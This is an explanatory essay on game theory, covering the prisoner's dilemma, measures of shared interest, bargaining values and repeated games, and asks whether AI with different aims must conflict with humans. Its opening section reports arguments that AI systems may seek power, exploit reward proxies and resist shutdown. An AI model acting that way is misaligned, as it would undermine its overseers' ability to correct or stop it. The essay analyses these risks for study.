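# Must agents with different aims conflict? What game theory shows, and what it implies for powerful AI

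## What it means for agents to differ and to conflict

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what several parties do. These parties, called agents or players, may be people, firms, states or computer programs. Agents often want different things and often follow different rules in pursuing them. Moral philosophers have long asked whether these differences must lead to conflict. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) safety now ask whether a powerful machine that follows rules humans do not share must work against humans.

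The question arises because developers cannot simply write their wishes into an AI system. In reinforcement learning, a central training method, a program receives a numerical reward for doing what its trainers want. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) explains that the reward is only a proxy for what the trainers want, that capable systems often find unintended ways to get it, and that the trainers can see what a system does but not why. Alignment, the degree to which an AI's objectives agree with those of the humans concerned, may therefore be poor even after successful training. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) gives the usual argument that poor alignment leads to conflict. Agents with a wide variety of final goals have an incentive to preserve and improve themselves and to gain power, because these help with almost any goal. If AI agents seek power on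 the scale of whole societies, they may compete with humanity for resources and influence.

No step of that argument requires malice, but each step holds only under certain conditions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses shutdown as an example. A system whose fixed objective makes no allowance for shutdown may prefer continued operation to being interrupted, and so favour resistance. With a different objective, or different constraints on its use, the same system might favour cooperating with the people who intervene. We can't predict whether it would favour resistance or cooperation just from knowing that its aims differ from human aims.

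### Different aims, opposed interests and fighting

People often conflate having different aims, having opposed interests and fighting, which can occur separately. Two agents have different aims when they want different things. If one neighbour grows roses and the other collects stamps, their aims differ but they have nothing to dispute. Agents have opposed interests when some outcome that is better for one is worse for the other, which usually requires a scarce thing that both can use. Fighting is an action, and opposed interests do not always lead to it. Two states can dispute a border for a century without firing a shot. Because fighting destroys part of what the parties want, there is often a settlement that both would prefer, so opposed interests alone do not explain a fight.

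"Conflict" also has a wider technical meaning. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses the word for any outcome that is not on the Pareto frontier in situations where interests partly agree and partly oppose. An outcome is on the frontier when no alternative would make one party better off without making another worse off. Wars and lawsuits count as conflict under this definition, and so does the overfishing of a lake by people who never quarrel. The definition covers only wasteful outcomes, which has an odd consequence for anyone worried about powerful AI. If an agent took everything quietly and efficiently, the outcome would be on the frontier and so would not count as conflict, however badly the other party fared.

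### Sharing a rule and sharing an aim

Agents who act on the same principle can still conflict. Kant argued this in *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), against the idea that the desire for happiness could serve as a universal moral law because everybody has it. If everyone acted on that desire, he replied, the result would be the "extreme opposite of harmony", because each will has a different object, namely that person's own welfare. He compared this to a pledge by Francis I of France about the emperor Charles V: "What my brother Charles wishes that I wish also". Charles wished for Milan. Both rulers followed the same rule, which was to have Milan for oneself, and they went to war over Milan. If Francis had wanted something else, they would have had less in common and less to fight about. Kant allowed that selfish purposes may happen to accord, but he thought such an accident was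 no basis for a law.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, distinguished agent-neutral from agent-relative theories of how to act. Agent-neutral theories give every agent a common aim, such as that there be less deception in the world. Agent-relative theories give each agent an aim of its own, such as that he himself should not deceive. The wording of this aim is the same for everybody, but "himself" refers to a different person each time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* describes Thomas Nagel's test for telling the two apart. If the letter p stands for the agent, a principle is agent-relative when p appears in the condition for having a reason, and agent-neutral when it does not. "If an act will make p's friend happy, p has reason to promote it" is therefore agent-relative, while "If an act will make someone happy, p has reason to promote it" is agent-neutral.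 Christine Korsgaard describes agent-relative reasons as "personal property", even though they are alike for everyone, and objective reasons as common property.

An agent-relative aim need not be selfish, as the friend in the example shows. Two agents of the same kind can also conflict. Suppose two people use copies of one AI assistant to look for a flat, and each copy aims to get the best flat for its own user. The copies have the same software and follow the same rule, but they become rivals as soon as both users like the same flat. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* distinguishes symmetric objectives, where two agents both want a prize that only one can win, from identical preferences, where they can win it only as a team.

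Agents can also share an aim but follow different rules. The same report describes an experiment with two copies of GPT-3.5, an older language model. The researchers trained one copy on the American practice of pulling to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on an Indian convention of pulling to the left. The two copies were supposed to clear a path, but they failed in 31 of 40 simulations. Copies without the special training failed in 2 of 40. The researchers call this miscoordination and reserve the word "conflict" for agents whose objectives differ. They expect such failures to become rarer as systems get better at communicating, but better communication would not necessarily resolve a conflict like the quarrel over Milan.

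### Utility functions and payoff tables

A utility function describes what an agent wants by assigning each outcome a number, so that the numbers represent how the agent ranks outcomes and weighs risks. *Multiagent Systems*, a textbook by Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009), gives the standard construction. The agent's best outcome gets a utility of 1 and its worst gets 0. For any outcome in between, there is a gamble between the best and the worst that the agent finds exactly as good as having that outcome for certain. The outcome's utility is the gamble's chance of yielding the best outcome, so a 70 per cent chance means a utility of 0.7. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, since adding a constant to all the numbers, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, leaves the preferences they represent unchanged. One agent's 3 is therefore not comparable with another's 3 without some further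 basis for comparison.

Textbooks call agents of this sort "self-interested". As Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham explain in *Self-Interested Agents and Utility Theory*, this means that each agent has its own preferences over states of the world and acts on them. It need not care only about itself or wish to harm others, so even an altruist can have a utility function.

A payoff table then sets out a situation. The rows are one agent's options, the columns are the other's, and each cell gives the row agent's utility followed by the column agent's. Take two drivers who approach each other in a country without traffic rules:

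| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a common-payoff game: the parties rank every outcome alike, and their only problem is to pick the same side. At the other extreme stands the zero-sum game, where whatever one party gains the other loses. In matching pennies each player shows heads or tails; the row player keeps both coins if they match, and the column player keeps them if they do not:

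| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

No agreement could help both players here. Most dealings between people are mixed-motive games, which fall between these extremes, and the degree of overlap turns out to matter a great deal. The best-known mixed-motive game is the prisoner's dilemma:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
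| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column agent cooperates, the row agent gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the column agent defects, the row agent gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning one that does better whatever the other agent does. The column agent can reason in the same way, so both defect and each gets 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes that each agent needs to know only its own payoffs to reach this result, and that the order of the payoffs matters more than the particular numbers.

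Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own. An agent that switched to cooperation while the other defected would drop from 1 to 0. In the driving game, both driving on the left and both driving on the right are equilibria. In matching pennies, one player would always have done better by showing the other face, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with even odds. An equilibrium can still be a poor outcome. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation would raise both agents' payoffs from 1 to 3, which is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off.

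Two more terms are needed to describe repeated dealings and bargaining. The discount factor is the weight, between 0 and 1, that an agent gives to the next period compared with the present one. With a discount factor of 0.9, a payoff of 3 in the next period is worth 2.7 now, and a payoff of 3 in every period forever, starting now, is worth 30. The expected total is also 30 if the agent doesn't discount but each round has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another. The disagreement point is what each party gets if bargaining fails. If two agents in the dilemma could negotiate a binding deal, but would both defect if the talks failed, their disagreement point would be 1 each.

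### Identical agents that defect, different agents that agree

Let the numbers in the dilemma stand for gold coins, and put the same program on both sides, one that wants as many coins as possible for itself. The two copies do not differ in character, intelligence or law of action, and by the reasoning above they both defect. (Some philosophers object that exact copies can expect to choose alike, so that each in effect chooses between 3 and 1. The standard analysis treats the two choices as independent.)

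The copies could be replaced with two agents that have different aims. One wants the total number of coins to be as large as possible, whoever holds them. The other wants the poorer party to have as many as possible, whatever the total. If one side cooperates and the other defects, the total is 5 and the poorer party has nothing; if both defect, the total is 2 and the poorer party has 1. So the first agent prefers the lopsided outcome and the second prefers mutual defection. But both like mutual cooperation best, because it gives a total of 6 and a minimum of 3. The first agent cooperates whatever the other does, since 6 beats 5 and 5 beats 2. Given that, the second does best to cooperate too, since a minimum of 3 beats a minimum of 0. They have no conflict, because they favour the same outcome. They are playing a different game from the selfish pair, because a game's payoffs are utilities,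 and theirs are not simply the coins each receives.

Agents' interests can be opposed only if they rank outcomes differently, though such a difference is not enough to produce a clash. If two agents ranked every complete outcome alike, their interests could not be opposed, but they might still miscoordinate or disagree about the facts. Agents can rank outcomes differently even if they share the same rule, temperament and form of aim. The selfish copies do, since each ranks highest the outcome in which it gets 5 and its twin gets nothing.

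Sometimes agents can gain from a deal only because they want different things. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bill owns a blue cap and Rose a red one, and each prefers the other's colour. If each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 3, both gain by swapping. If both preferred red, Rose would not want to swap. But their different tastes do not guarantee the exchange. Each would most like to have both caps, worth 4, so if they must choose separately whether to hand over a cap, they face a prisoner's dilemma.

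Parfit proved more generally that an agent-neutral theory of how to act, meaning one that gives all agents common aims, cannot be directly collectively self-defeating. A theory is self-defeating in this sense when everyone's aims under it are certain to be worse achieved if everyone successfully follows it than if nobody does. Self-interest is self-defeating in this way in the prisoner's dilemma. This cannot happen with common aims, because if the agents' acts together produce the best outcome by the common standard, none of them could have improved it by acting otherwise, so each was already following the theory. But agents can all follow such a theory without reaching the best outcome. In one of Parfit's cases, two agents with a common aim each do the best thing possible given what the other does, and still produce only the third-best outcome.

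### What it assumes to give an AI a utility function

All of this assumes that we can write down an agent's utilities, which may not be true for an AI. The usual justification is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. Under this theorem, an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves as if it maximised the expected value of a utility function. The axioms include completeness, which requires the agent to prefer one option or be indifferent for every pair of options. Transitivity requires that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Continuity requires that such an agent find some gamble between A and C exactly as good as B.

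Each axiom can fail. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) observes that people weighing competing considerations often have to choose between options that are incomparable for them, which violates completeness. Continuity excludes strict priorities, as *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) notes. For example, an agent that will never risk breaking a promise, whatever the gain, would refuse a fortune that came with a one-in-a-billion chance of breaking its word. However small the chance, the agent never finds the gamble as good as declining, so no ordinary utility function describes it. It therefore helps to speak of an agent's law of action, the rule by which it chooses, which is a broader concept than a utility function.

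*Math for AI safety* (2026) adds that the classical picture assumes unlimited computing power, which no real system has, and that a theory able to predict an agent's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance. Nobody has such a theory yet, so researchers measure preferences in finished systems instead. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. A single ranking per model and topic predicted about 94 per cent of the choices the researchers had held back, which looks like strong evidence of a utility function. They also gave the models writing tasks and told them that if their work won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome, which was sometimes one the model ranked high and sometimes one it ranked low. Judges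 who did not know which was which preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, excluding ties, which is indistinguishable from chance. Simply urging the models to do well produced the better work 76.8 per cent of the time. A motive might show itself in ways other than essay quality, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model will try to bring about the outcomes it ranks high.

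Even a perfectly coherent utility function would leave most of the question open, because the axioms require preferences to be consistent but don't limit their content. The axioms don't settle whether an AI's aims refer to itself or are common to everyone, whether a modest amount of resources would satisfy them, or whether they leave room for human interests when the AI has discretion. Some experts doubt that AI systems have goals of their own. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, one participant attributed the harm to human values imprinted on the model. Another counted any harmful action outside human intention as "pursuing a goal", even if the AI didn't come to have that goal as a person would. The second usage is enough for game theory, because a payoff table requires only a ranking that predicts what the agent will do, whether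 or not anything in the machine resembles wanting.

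## How much interest two agents share

Most payoff tables fall between the full agreement of the driving game and the full opposition of matching pennies. Game theorists and AI safety researchers have proposed several ways to measure where a table falls between them. These measures mostly agree about the two extremes but differ widely on the prisoner's dilemma. This is because "shared interest" can mean that two agents have a lot to gain together, that their separate choices lead to the same outcome, or that each in fact acts for the other's good.

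### Splitting a game into two

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, split any two-player game into a common-payoff game and a zero-sum game. Let u1 and u2 be the two players' payoffs in some cell of the table. The common part gives both players the average, (u1 + u2)/2. The competitive part gives the first player (u1 − u2)/2 and the second player the negative of that. Adding the parts together restores the original payoffs, and no other pair of such games adds up to the same table. For the prisoner's dilemma the split looks like this:

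| Row's choice, column's choice | Payoffs | Common part | Competitive part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0, 5 | 2.5, 2.5 | −2.5, 2.5 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, −2.5 |
| Defect, defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The common part is highest when both agents cooperate. If the agents played only that part, neither would defect, since defecting would lower an agent's payoff by 0.5 against a cooperator and by 1.5 against a defector. In the competitive part, defecting raises an agent's payoff by 2.5 whatever the other agent does. The net gain from defecting is therefore 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, as in the original game. So the agents do have a common interest, but the competitive incentive to defect is stronger. When both defect, neither gets ahead of the other, and each receives 2 less than if both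 had cooperated.

### A settlement with side payments

Kalai and Kalai use the split to propose a settlement for two players who can sign a binding agreement and pay each other. The players choose the outcome with the largest total payoff and share it equally. They then adjust the shares by what each player would get if both played the competitive part as well as they could. The result is the cooperative-competitive value, or "coco value".

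The main example has two hot-dog sellers, each of whom must choose between an airport with 40 customers and a beach with 100. The first seller earns $1 per hot dog and the second earns $2. If they choose the same place, they share its customers equally.

| | Airport | Beach |
|---|---|---|
| **Airport** | 20, 40 | 40, 200 |
| **Beach** | 100, 80 | 50, 100 |

Each seller does better at the beach whatever the other does, so without an agreement the first earns $50 and the second $100. Their combined earnings are highest when the first goes to the airport and the second to the beach, which brings in $240, or $120 each if split equally. In the competitive part, both sellers again choose the beach, which adds $25 to the second seller's share and takes $25 from the first's. The coco value is therefore $95 for the first seller and $145 for the second. To reach it, the second seller earns $200 at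 the beach and pays the first $55. Each is then $45 better off than without the agreement.

In the prisoner's dilemma the competitive part is worth 0 to each player, so the coco value is 3 each and no money changes hands. The agreement still has to be binding, because each player would gain 2 by breaking it.

*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011), a shorter account, lists five conditions that only this settlement satisfies. The total must be as large as possible. A player whose payoff is higher than the other's in every cell must end up with more. Adding a constant to a player's payoffs must add the same constant to that player's share. Adding an option that merely duplicates a mixture of existing options must change nothing. A player must never lose by gaining an option. The settlement also rewards the power to do harm, even though these conditions sound fair.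 Suppose the first player can choose between an outcome that gives both players 2 and one that gives the first player 2 and the second nothing. The coco value is then 3 for the first player and 1 for the second, who in effect pays 1 to avoid being harmed. If carrying out the threat would reduce the first player's payoff by more than the second's, the threat would have no value and each would get 2.

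One party's knowledge can also raise the pair's total while lowering the other party's share. In a variant of the hot-dog example, the beach has 200 customers on sunny days and none on cloudy days, and the two are equally likely. If neither seller can predict the weather, the coco value is still $95 and $145. If only the second seller can predict it, the total rises from $240 to $260, but the first seller's share falls to $85.

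The proposal applies only to two players who can make side payments and binding agreements and who are indifferent to risk, meaning that an extra dollar is worth the same to them however many they have. The split itself works for more players, but its competitive part relies on the minmax value, which has no agreed counterpart for three.

### Games with a shared function

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley introduced a different idea of common ground in 1996, the potential game. In such a game, there is a single function of the outcomes, called the potential. Whenever one player alone changes its choice, its own payoff changes by exactly as much as the potential does. The players may have quite different payoffs, yet they all act as if they were trying to increase the potential.

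The prisoner's dilemma is a potential game. Its potential can be set at 0 for mutual cooperation, 2 for each outcome in which only one agent defects, and 3 for mutual defection. An agent that abandons mutual cooperation raises its payoff from 3 to 5, and the potential also rises by 2. If the other agent then defects, its payoff rises from 0 to 1, and the potential also rises by 1. So the two agents behave as though they shared the goal of maximizing the potential, but the potential is highest at mutual defection, the outcome with the lowest total payoff.

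If a finite game has a potential, players who improve their own payoffs one at a time must eventually stop, because every move raises the potential and there are only finitely many outcomes. They stop at an equilibrium in which nobody needs to randomise. Matching pennies has no potential, because one player or the other always wants to switch. Four switches, each worth 2 to the player who makes it, bring the players back to where they started. A potential would have to rise by 8 over those switches and also return to its starting value, which is impossible.

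*Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a scale from 0 to 1. It separates a game's incentives into a part that has a potential and a "harmonic" part that makes players cycle, as in matching pennies. "Potentialness" is the size of the first part divided by the sum of the two sizes. The researchers generated a million random games of each size and tested a standard learning algorithm on games across the scale. Among games with a suitable equilibrium, the algorithm rarely reached one when potentialness was below 0.4 and mostly did when it was above 0.6. Average potentialness fell as they added players or options, so large random games are less likely to settle.

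Potentialness helps predict whether automated bidders will converge on stable prices, but it doesn't measure how much interest the players share. Matching pennies scores 0.00 and the prisoner's dilemma scores 1.00, the maximum. The battle of the sexes, in which a couple want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments, scores only 0.94 in the version the researchers used, though most people would say that the couple have more in common than the two prisoners.

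The explanation is that potentialness ignores the part of a player's payoff that depends only on the other players' choices. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Parrilo 2010) calls this the "nonstrategic" component and separates it from the potential and harmonic components. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent gets 4 on average over its own two options if the other cooperates, and 0.5 if the other defects, so each agent harms the other by 3.5 on average when it defects. Neither agent can change this part of its own payoff, so it doesn't affect the equilibrium, but it is the reason mutual defection is bad.

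### One number for alignment

AI safety researchers have looked for a number that measures how aligned the players of any game are, on a scale from zero-sum games to common-payoff games. They wanted it partly to find out whether power becomes scarcer as players' interests diverge.

The correlation between the two players' payoffs across the cells of the table is an obvious measure of shared interest, but it gives every cell the same weight, including cells that nobody would choose. It is +1 for the driving game, −1 for matching pennies and about −0.69 for the prisoner's dilemma. The dilemma's value is negative because each agent's largest payoff comes at the other's expense. Suppose each agent in the dilemma gains a third option, a bomb that leaves both at −100. The correlation rises above 0.99 because both do so badly when a bomb is used, even though neither would ever use it and both would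 still defect.

Another candidate is the gap between the largest total the players could reach and the total they would have if each could get its own favourite outcome at the same time. In the prisoner's dilemma the largest total is 6 and the two favourites add up to 10, so the gap is 4. In a common-payoff game the gap is zero. The gap helps separate two kinds of loss. If both agents defect, their total is 2, which is 8 short of 10. They lose 4 of those 8 points because their favourite outcomes are incompatible, and no agreement could recover them. They lose the other 4 by failing to cooperate, which would have given them a total of 6. The gap works less well as a scale of alignment because it depends on the size of the payoffs. It is only 2 for matching pennies, which would rank the prisoner's dilemma as the more hostile game, but the order would reverse if the coins were worth three times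 as much.

A third approach measures alignment by what the agents do. With agent A's strategy held fixed, B's available choices give A a range of possible payoffs. B's alignment with A is the position of A's actual payoff in that range, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cooperates scores 1 and an agent that defects scores 0. Alignment can therefore run in one direction only, as it should. If A cooperates and B defects, A is fully aligned with B, but B is not aligned with A at all. The measure doesn't use B's utilities, so it also works for an agent without coherent preferences. But the score reveals little about B's motives. A selfish agent that cooperates only because a contract forces it to would score 1. The score is also undefined when B's choice makes no difference to A's payoff, as in matching pennies if A picks heads or tails with equal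 probability.

One can capture incentives by comparing how B ranks its own options with how A would like B to rank them. In the prisoner's dilemma the two rankings are opposite, because B prefers to defect and A wants B to cooperate. This explains why the agents defect, but by this measure they are complete opponents, even though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

The dilemma disappears if the agents care enough about each other. Suppose the payoffs are gold coins again, and each agent values the other's coins at some fraction of its own. Defecting against a cooperator gains 2 coins and costs the other agent 3, so an agent that values the other's coins at more than two-thirds of its own will cooperate. Defecting against a defector gains 1 and costs the other 4, so a fraction above one-quarter is enough. Above two-thirds, then, both agents cooperate whatever the other does.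 Their aims needn't be identical, but mild concern is not enough, because below one-quarter both agents defect whatever the other does, as egoists would.

These measures all start from a payoff table, but *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) starts from goals. It defines a population's misalignment as the chance that two members picked at random hold incompatible goals. If six agents out of ten want one thing and four want something that excludes it, 24 of the 45 possible pairs are in conflict, and misalignment is about 0.53. In a large population, misalignment is highest when the agents are evenly divided among the goals, and it approaches 1/2 for two goals, 2/3 for three and 3/4 for four. The researchers calculate a separate score for each area of life and weight it by how much the agents care about that area. In one example, a customer, a shop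 and the shop's recommendation software have a misalignment of 0.09 over groceries, where everyone gains from a quick order, and 0.42 over household goods, where the customer wants to avoid impulse purchases. Unlike a single payoff table, these separate scores show that the same parties can be allies in one matter and opponents in another.

The approach is of little use for the prisoner's dilemma, because the degree of conflict between two goals is an input the analyst has to supply. The model also treats identical goals as compatible by definition. If both players have the goal "as many coins as possible for myself", they count as perfectly aligned, although they both defect. The analyst would have to name the players in the goals, as in "coins for Ann" and "coins for Bob", to register any conflict. Averaging over areas can also hide a serious conflict in one of them. Kierans and colleagues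 model a self-driving car that meets a pedestrian, with eight areas that range from hitting the pedestrian to keeping an appropriate speed. Even when they assumed that the two parties' goals conflicted completely in every area, overall misalignment stayed low almost throughout, because most of the areas mattered little to the pedestrian. The researchers note that the model leaves out whether an agent's actions turn out well or badly for it.

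### No common unit

Adding one agent's utility to another's, as several of these measures do, assumes a common unit, which utilities lack. Suppose we double all the row agent's numbers in the prisoner's dilemma, so that the payoffs become:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 6, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 10, 0 | 2, 1 |

Neither agent's preferences have changed, and both still defect. But the common part now peaks at 5, when the row agent defects and the column agent cooperates. Kalai and Kalai's method would recommend that outcome, followed by a side payment of 4.5 from row to column. The game is also no longer a potential game in the strict sense, and its potentialness drops from 1 to about 0.91. The threshold for how much the row agent must care about the other rises from two-thirds to four-thirds.

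Money removes the difficulty for the hot-dog sellers, because a dollar that one pays is a dollar that the other receives. This gives them a common unit of income, but not of welfare. If one seller is rich and the other poor, maximising their joint income may not do them the most good. When the parties have nothing they can transfer at a constant rate, the size of their common interest depends partly on the scale someone chose for each agent's utilities. Correlation and the measure based on B's conduct avoid this problem, because changing the scale of either agent's utilities does not affect them. For the same reason, they give no information about the stakes, so a quarrel over a parking space can score the same as one over a country.

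### The stag hunt

Even a correct measure of shared interest would not tell us whether the agents will succeed in acting on it. The standard example is the stag hunt, also called the assurance game, which takes its name from a story by Rousseau. Two hunters can each go after a stag, which takes both of them to catch, or a hare, which either can catch alone:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
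| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both hunters like catching the stag best, and neither could gain by abandoning a partner who hunts it, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma. But hunting hares is an equilibrium too. A hunter who goes after the stag gets 4 if the other does the same and nothing otherwise, while a hare is worth 3 for certain. The stag is therefore the better choice only if the chance that the other hunter will join in is above 75 per cent. A hunter who puts the chance at 70 per cent should go for the hare, even if the other is willing to hunt the stag. Two hunters who trust each other's goodwill can still both choose hares if each suspects that the other has doubts.

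The measures disagree about this game as well:

| | Correlation of payoffs | Gap between favourites and best total | Potentialness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Driving game** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Stag hunt** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | −0.69 | 4 | 1 |
| **Matching pennies** | −1 | 2 | 0 |

The hunters are as well aligned as two drivers who only want to avoid a crash if we measure by the gap, but their interests are unrelated if we measure by correlation. The potential is again a poor guide to what is good for them. If we set it at 0 where one hunts the stag alone, it is 1 where both hunt the stag and 3 where both hunt hares. The last two outcomes are peaks, where neither hunter would want to switch alone, but the higher peak is worse for both. For similar reasons, researchers who study delegation games, in which people act through AI agents, measure the agents' alignment separately from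 their ability to cooperate.

The two games also have different remedies. In the stag hunt, two hunters who convince each other that they will turn up need no contract, because neither then wants to stay away. In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent would defect even if it were certain that the other would cooperate, unless something outside the single game gave it a reason not to.

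## How repeated dealings sustain cooperation

The most familiar reason not to defect is that the two agents will meet again. An agent that defects against a cooperator gains 2 in that round, but its partner can then defect in every later round. This threat deters defection only if the agent values the future enough.

### When punishment outweighs temptation

Game theorists label the four payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma T, R, P and S. T (temptation) is what an agent gets by defecting against a cooperator, R (reward) is what each gets when both cooperate, P (punishment) is what each gets when both defect, and S (the sucker's payoff) is what an agent gets by cooperating with a defector. In the table used so far, these are 5, 3, 1 and 0. Suppose both agents follow grim trigger, the strategy of cooperating until somebody defects and then defecting for ever.

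Let δ be the discount factor. An agent that always cooperates gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ). An agent that defects now gets T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

For payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5:

| Discount factor | Value of cooperating for ever | Value of defecting now |
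|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.00 | 5.67 |
| 0.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 0.6 | 7.50 | 6.50 |
| 0.9 | 30.00 | 14.00 |

Putting off the defection doesn't help, because the agent faces the same comparison in every round. The threat is also credible, because once an agent expects its partner to defect for ever, its own best reply is to defect for ever too.

Unlike several of the measures of shared interest, the threshold does not depend on the units of utility. Doubling one agent's payoffs to 10, 6 and 2 still gives 0.5. But a real difference in preferences does change it. If the partner's payoffs are 10, 4 and 1, its threshold is 6/9, or about 0.67. With a discount factor of 0.6 for both agents, the first would rather cooperate (7.5 against 6.5) but the partner would rather defect (11.5 against 10). The first agent can't prevent this by threatening a harsher punishment. It already threatens the worst one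 it has, since a partner that always defects is sure of at least 1 per round. Cooperation therefore requires each agent to meet its own threshold, and the first agent will also defect if it knows its partner's payoffs.

The relationship may also end by chance. If an agent has a discount factor of 0.9 but there is only a 50 per cent chance of another round, a payoff in the next round carries a weight of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. This is below 0.5, so steady cooperation fails: it is worth 5.45, and defecting is worth 5.82. Neither agent has become greedier or less patient. (An agent that could end the game for good on its own terms would escape the punishment altogether.)

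Two agents that cannot sustain steady cooperation may still be able to take turns, with one defecting while the other cooperates and the roles swapping each round. With the standard payoffs, the agent whose turn it is to lose gets 0 now but expects 5 in the next round. If refusing means mutual defection forever, it does at least as well by accepting the loss at any discount factor of 0.25 or more. Turn-taking would also work for the mismatched pair at 0.6, if the partner also gets 0 when it alone cooperates. So the same two agents can have several possible stable arrangements, which differ in how much each agent gets.

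### The folk theorem

The general result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. It states that if the game has no known end and the players are patient enough, any feasible average payoffs that give every player more than its minmax value can result from an equilibrium. Payoffs are feasible if the players could produce them by some mixture of the outcomes in the table. A player's minmax value is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. In the prisoner's dilemma, this value is 1.

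In the simplest proof, the players keep to an agreed pattern and hold anyone who departs from it to the minmax value for ever. But punishing can lower the punisher's own payoff, and then the threat is not credible. James Friedman avoided this in 1971 by having the players return to an equilibrium of the single game, as grim trigger does. This works for any pattern that all the players prefer to that equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin extended the result to harsher punishments in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (1986). In one of their examples, a player must accept −2 in every round to hold the other to 0. For two players, their solution is for each to hold the other to its minmax value for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the agreed pattern. The punishment restarts if either departs from it, which gives both a reason to complete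 it.

With three or more players, the theorem also requires that the players' payoffs can vary independently. Otherwise the group may have no way to reward those who carry out a punishment. Fudenberg and Maskin illustrate the problem with a game in which three players always receive the same payoff. Each chooses one of two options, and all of them get 1 if they choose alike and 0 otherwise. Any two can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other, so the minmax value is 0, but the two then get 0 as well. However patient the players are, no equilibrium gives them an average below 1/4. The theorem's failure here does the players no harm, since it only rules out some very bad equilibria.

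The proofs also assume that all players have the same discount factor and can see what the others did. They do not require the players to be alike in any other way or to care about one another. Agents with quite different aims can therefore cooperate indefinitely, provided that each prefers keeping the agreement to the consequences of breaking it.

But the theorem also applies to arrangements that few people would call cooperation. Suppose two agents in the standard dilemma repeat a cycle of five rounds. In two of them both cooperate, and in the other three the first agent cooperates while the second defects. The first agent averages 1.2 per round and the second 4.2. With a discount factor of 0.95, neither agent gains by departing from the cycle if any departure leads to permanent defection. The first agent accepts this because mutual defection would give it only 1, even though the second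 agent's gain over mutual defection is sixteen times as large. The theorem gives no reason to expect an equal split rather than this one, or either of them rather than mutual defection in every round, which is also an equilibrium.

### Known endings and mistaken signals

If the agents know which round will be the last, the argument for cooperation fails. Defecting in the last round has no later consequences, so both agents defect in it. Since they will defect in the last round whatever happens before it, defecting in the next-to-last round can't make the future any worse, so both defect there as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. In a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known, fixed number of times, the only equilibrium outcome is therefore defection in every round.

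A little doubt about the other agent can restore cooperation. Fudenberg and Maskin suppose that each player has a small chance of being a type that follows grim trigger whatever its interests. An ordinary player then has a reason to cooperate, because defecting would lose it the chance of a long run of mutual cooperation with such a partner. With the standard payoffs and no discounting, their argument shows that if this chance is 1 in 20, there is an equilibrium in which both players cooperate as long as at least 50 rounds remain, and if it is 1 in 100, at least 250 rounds must remain. But by assuming other kinds of irrational player, Fudenberg and Maskin could support any outcome that the folk theorem allows, so their argument doesn't single out cooperation.

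Another remedy is to have agents post a deposit that they forfeit if they defect. Defecting against a cooperator in the last round gains an agent 2, so a deposit worth more than 2 would remove the temptation. *Refundable Deposits* (2026) analyses such schemes and finds that patient players can use them to reach any feasible payoffs that give each player more than it gets in its worst equilibrium of the single game. Unlike the folk theorem, however, these schemes require someone to hold the deposits.

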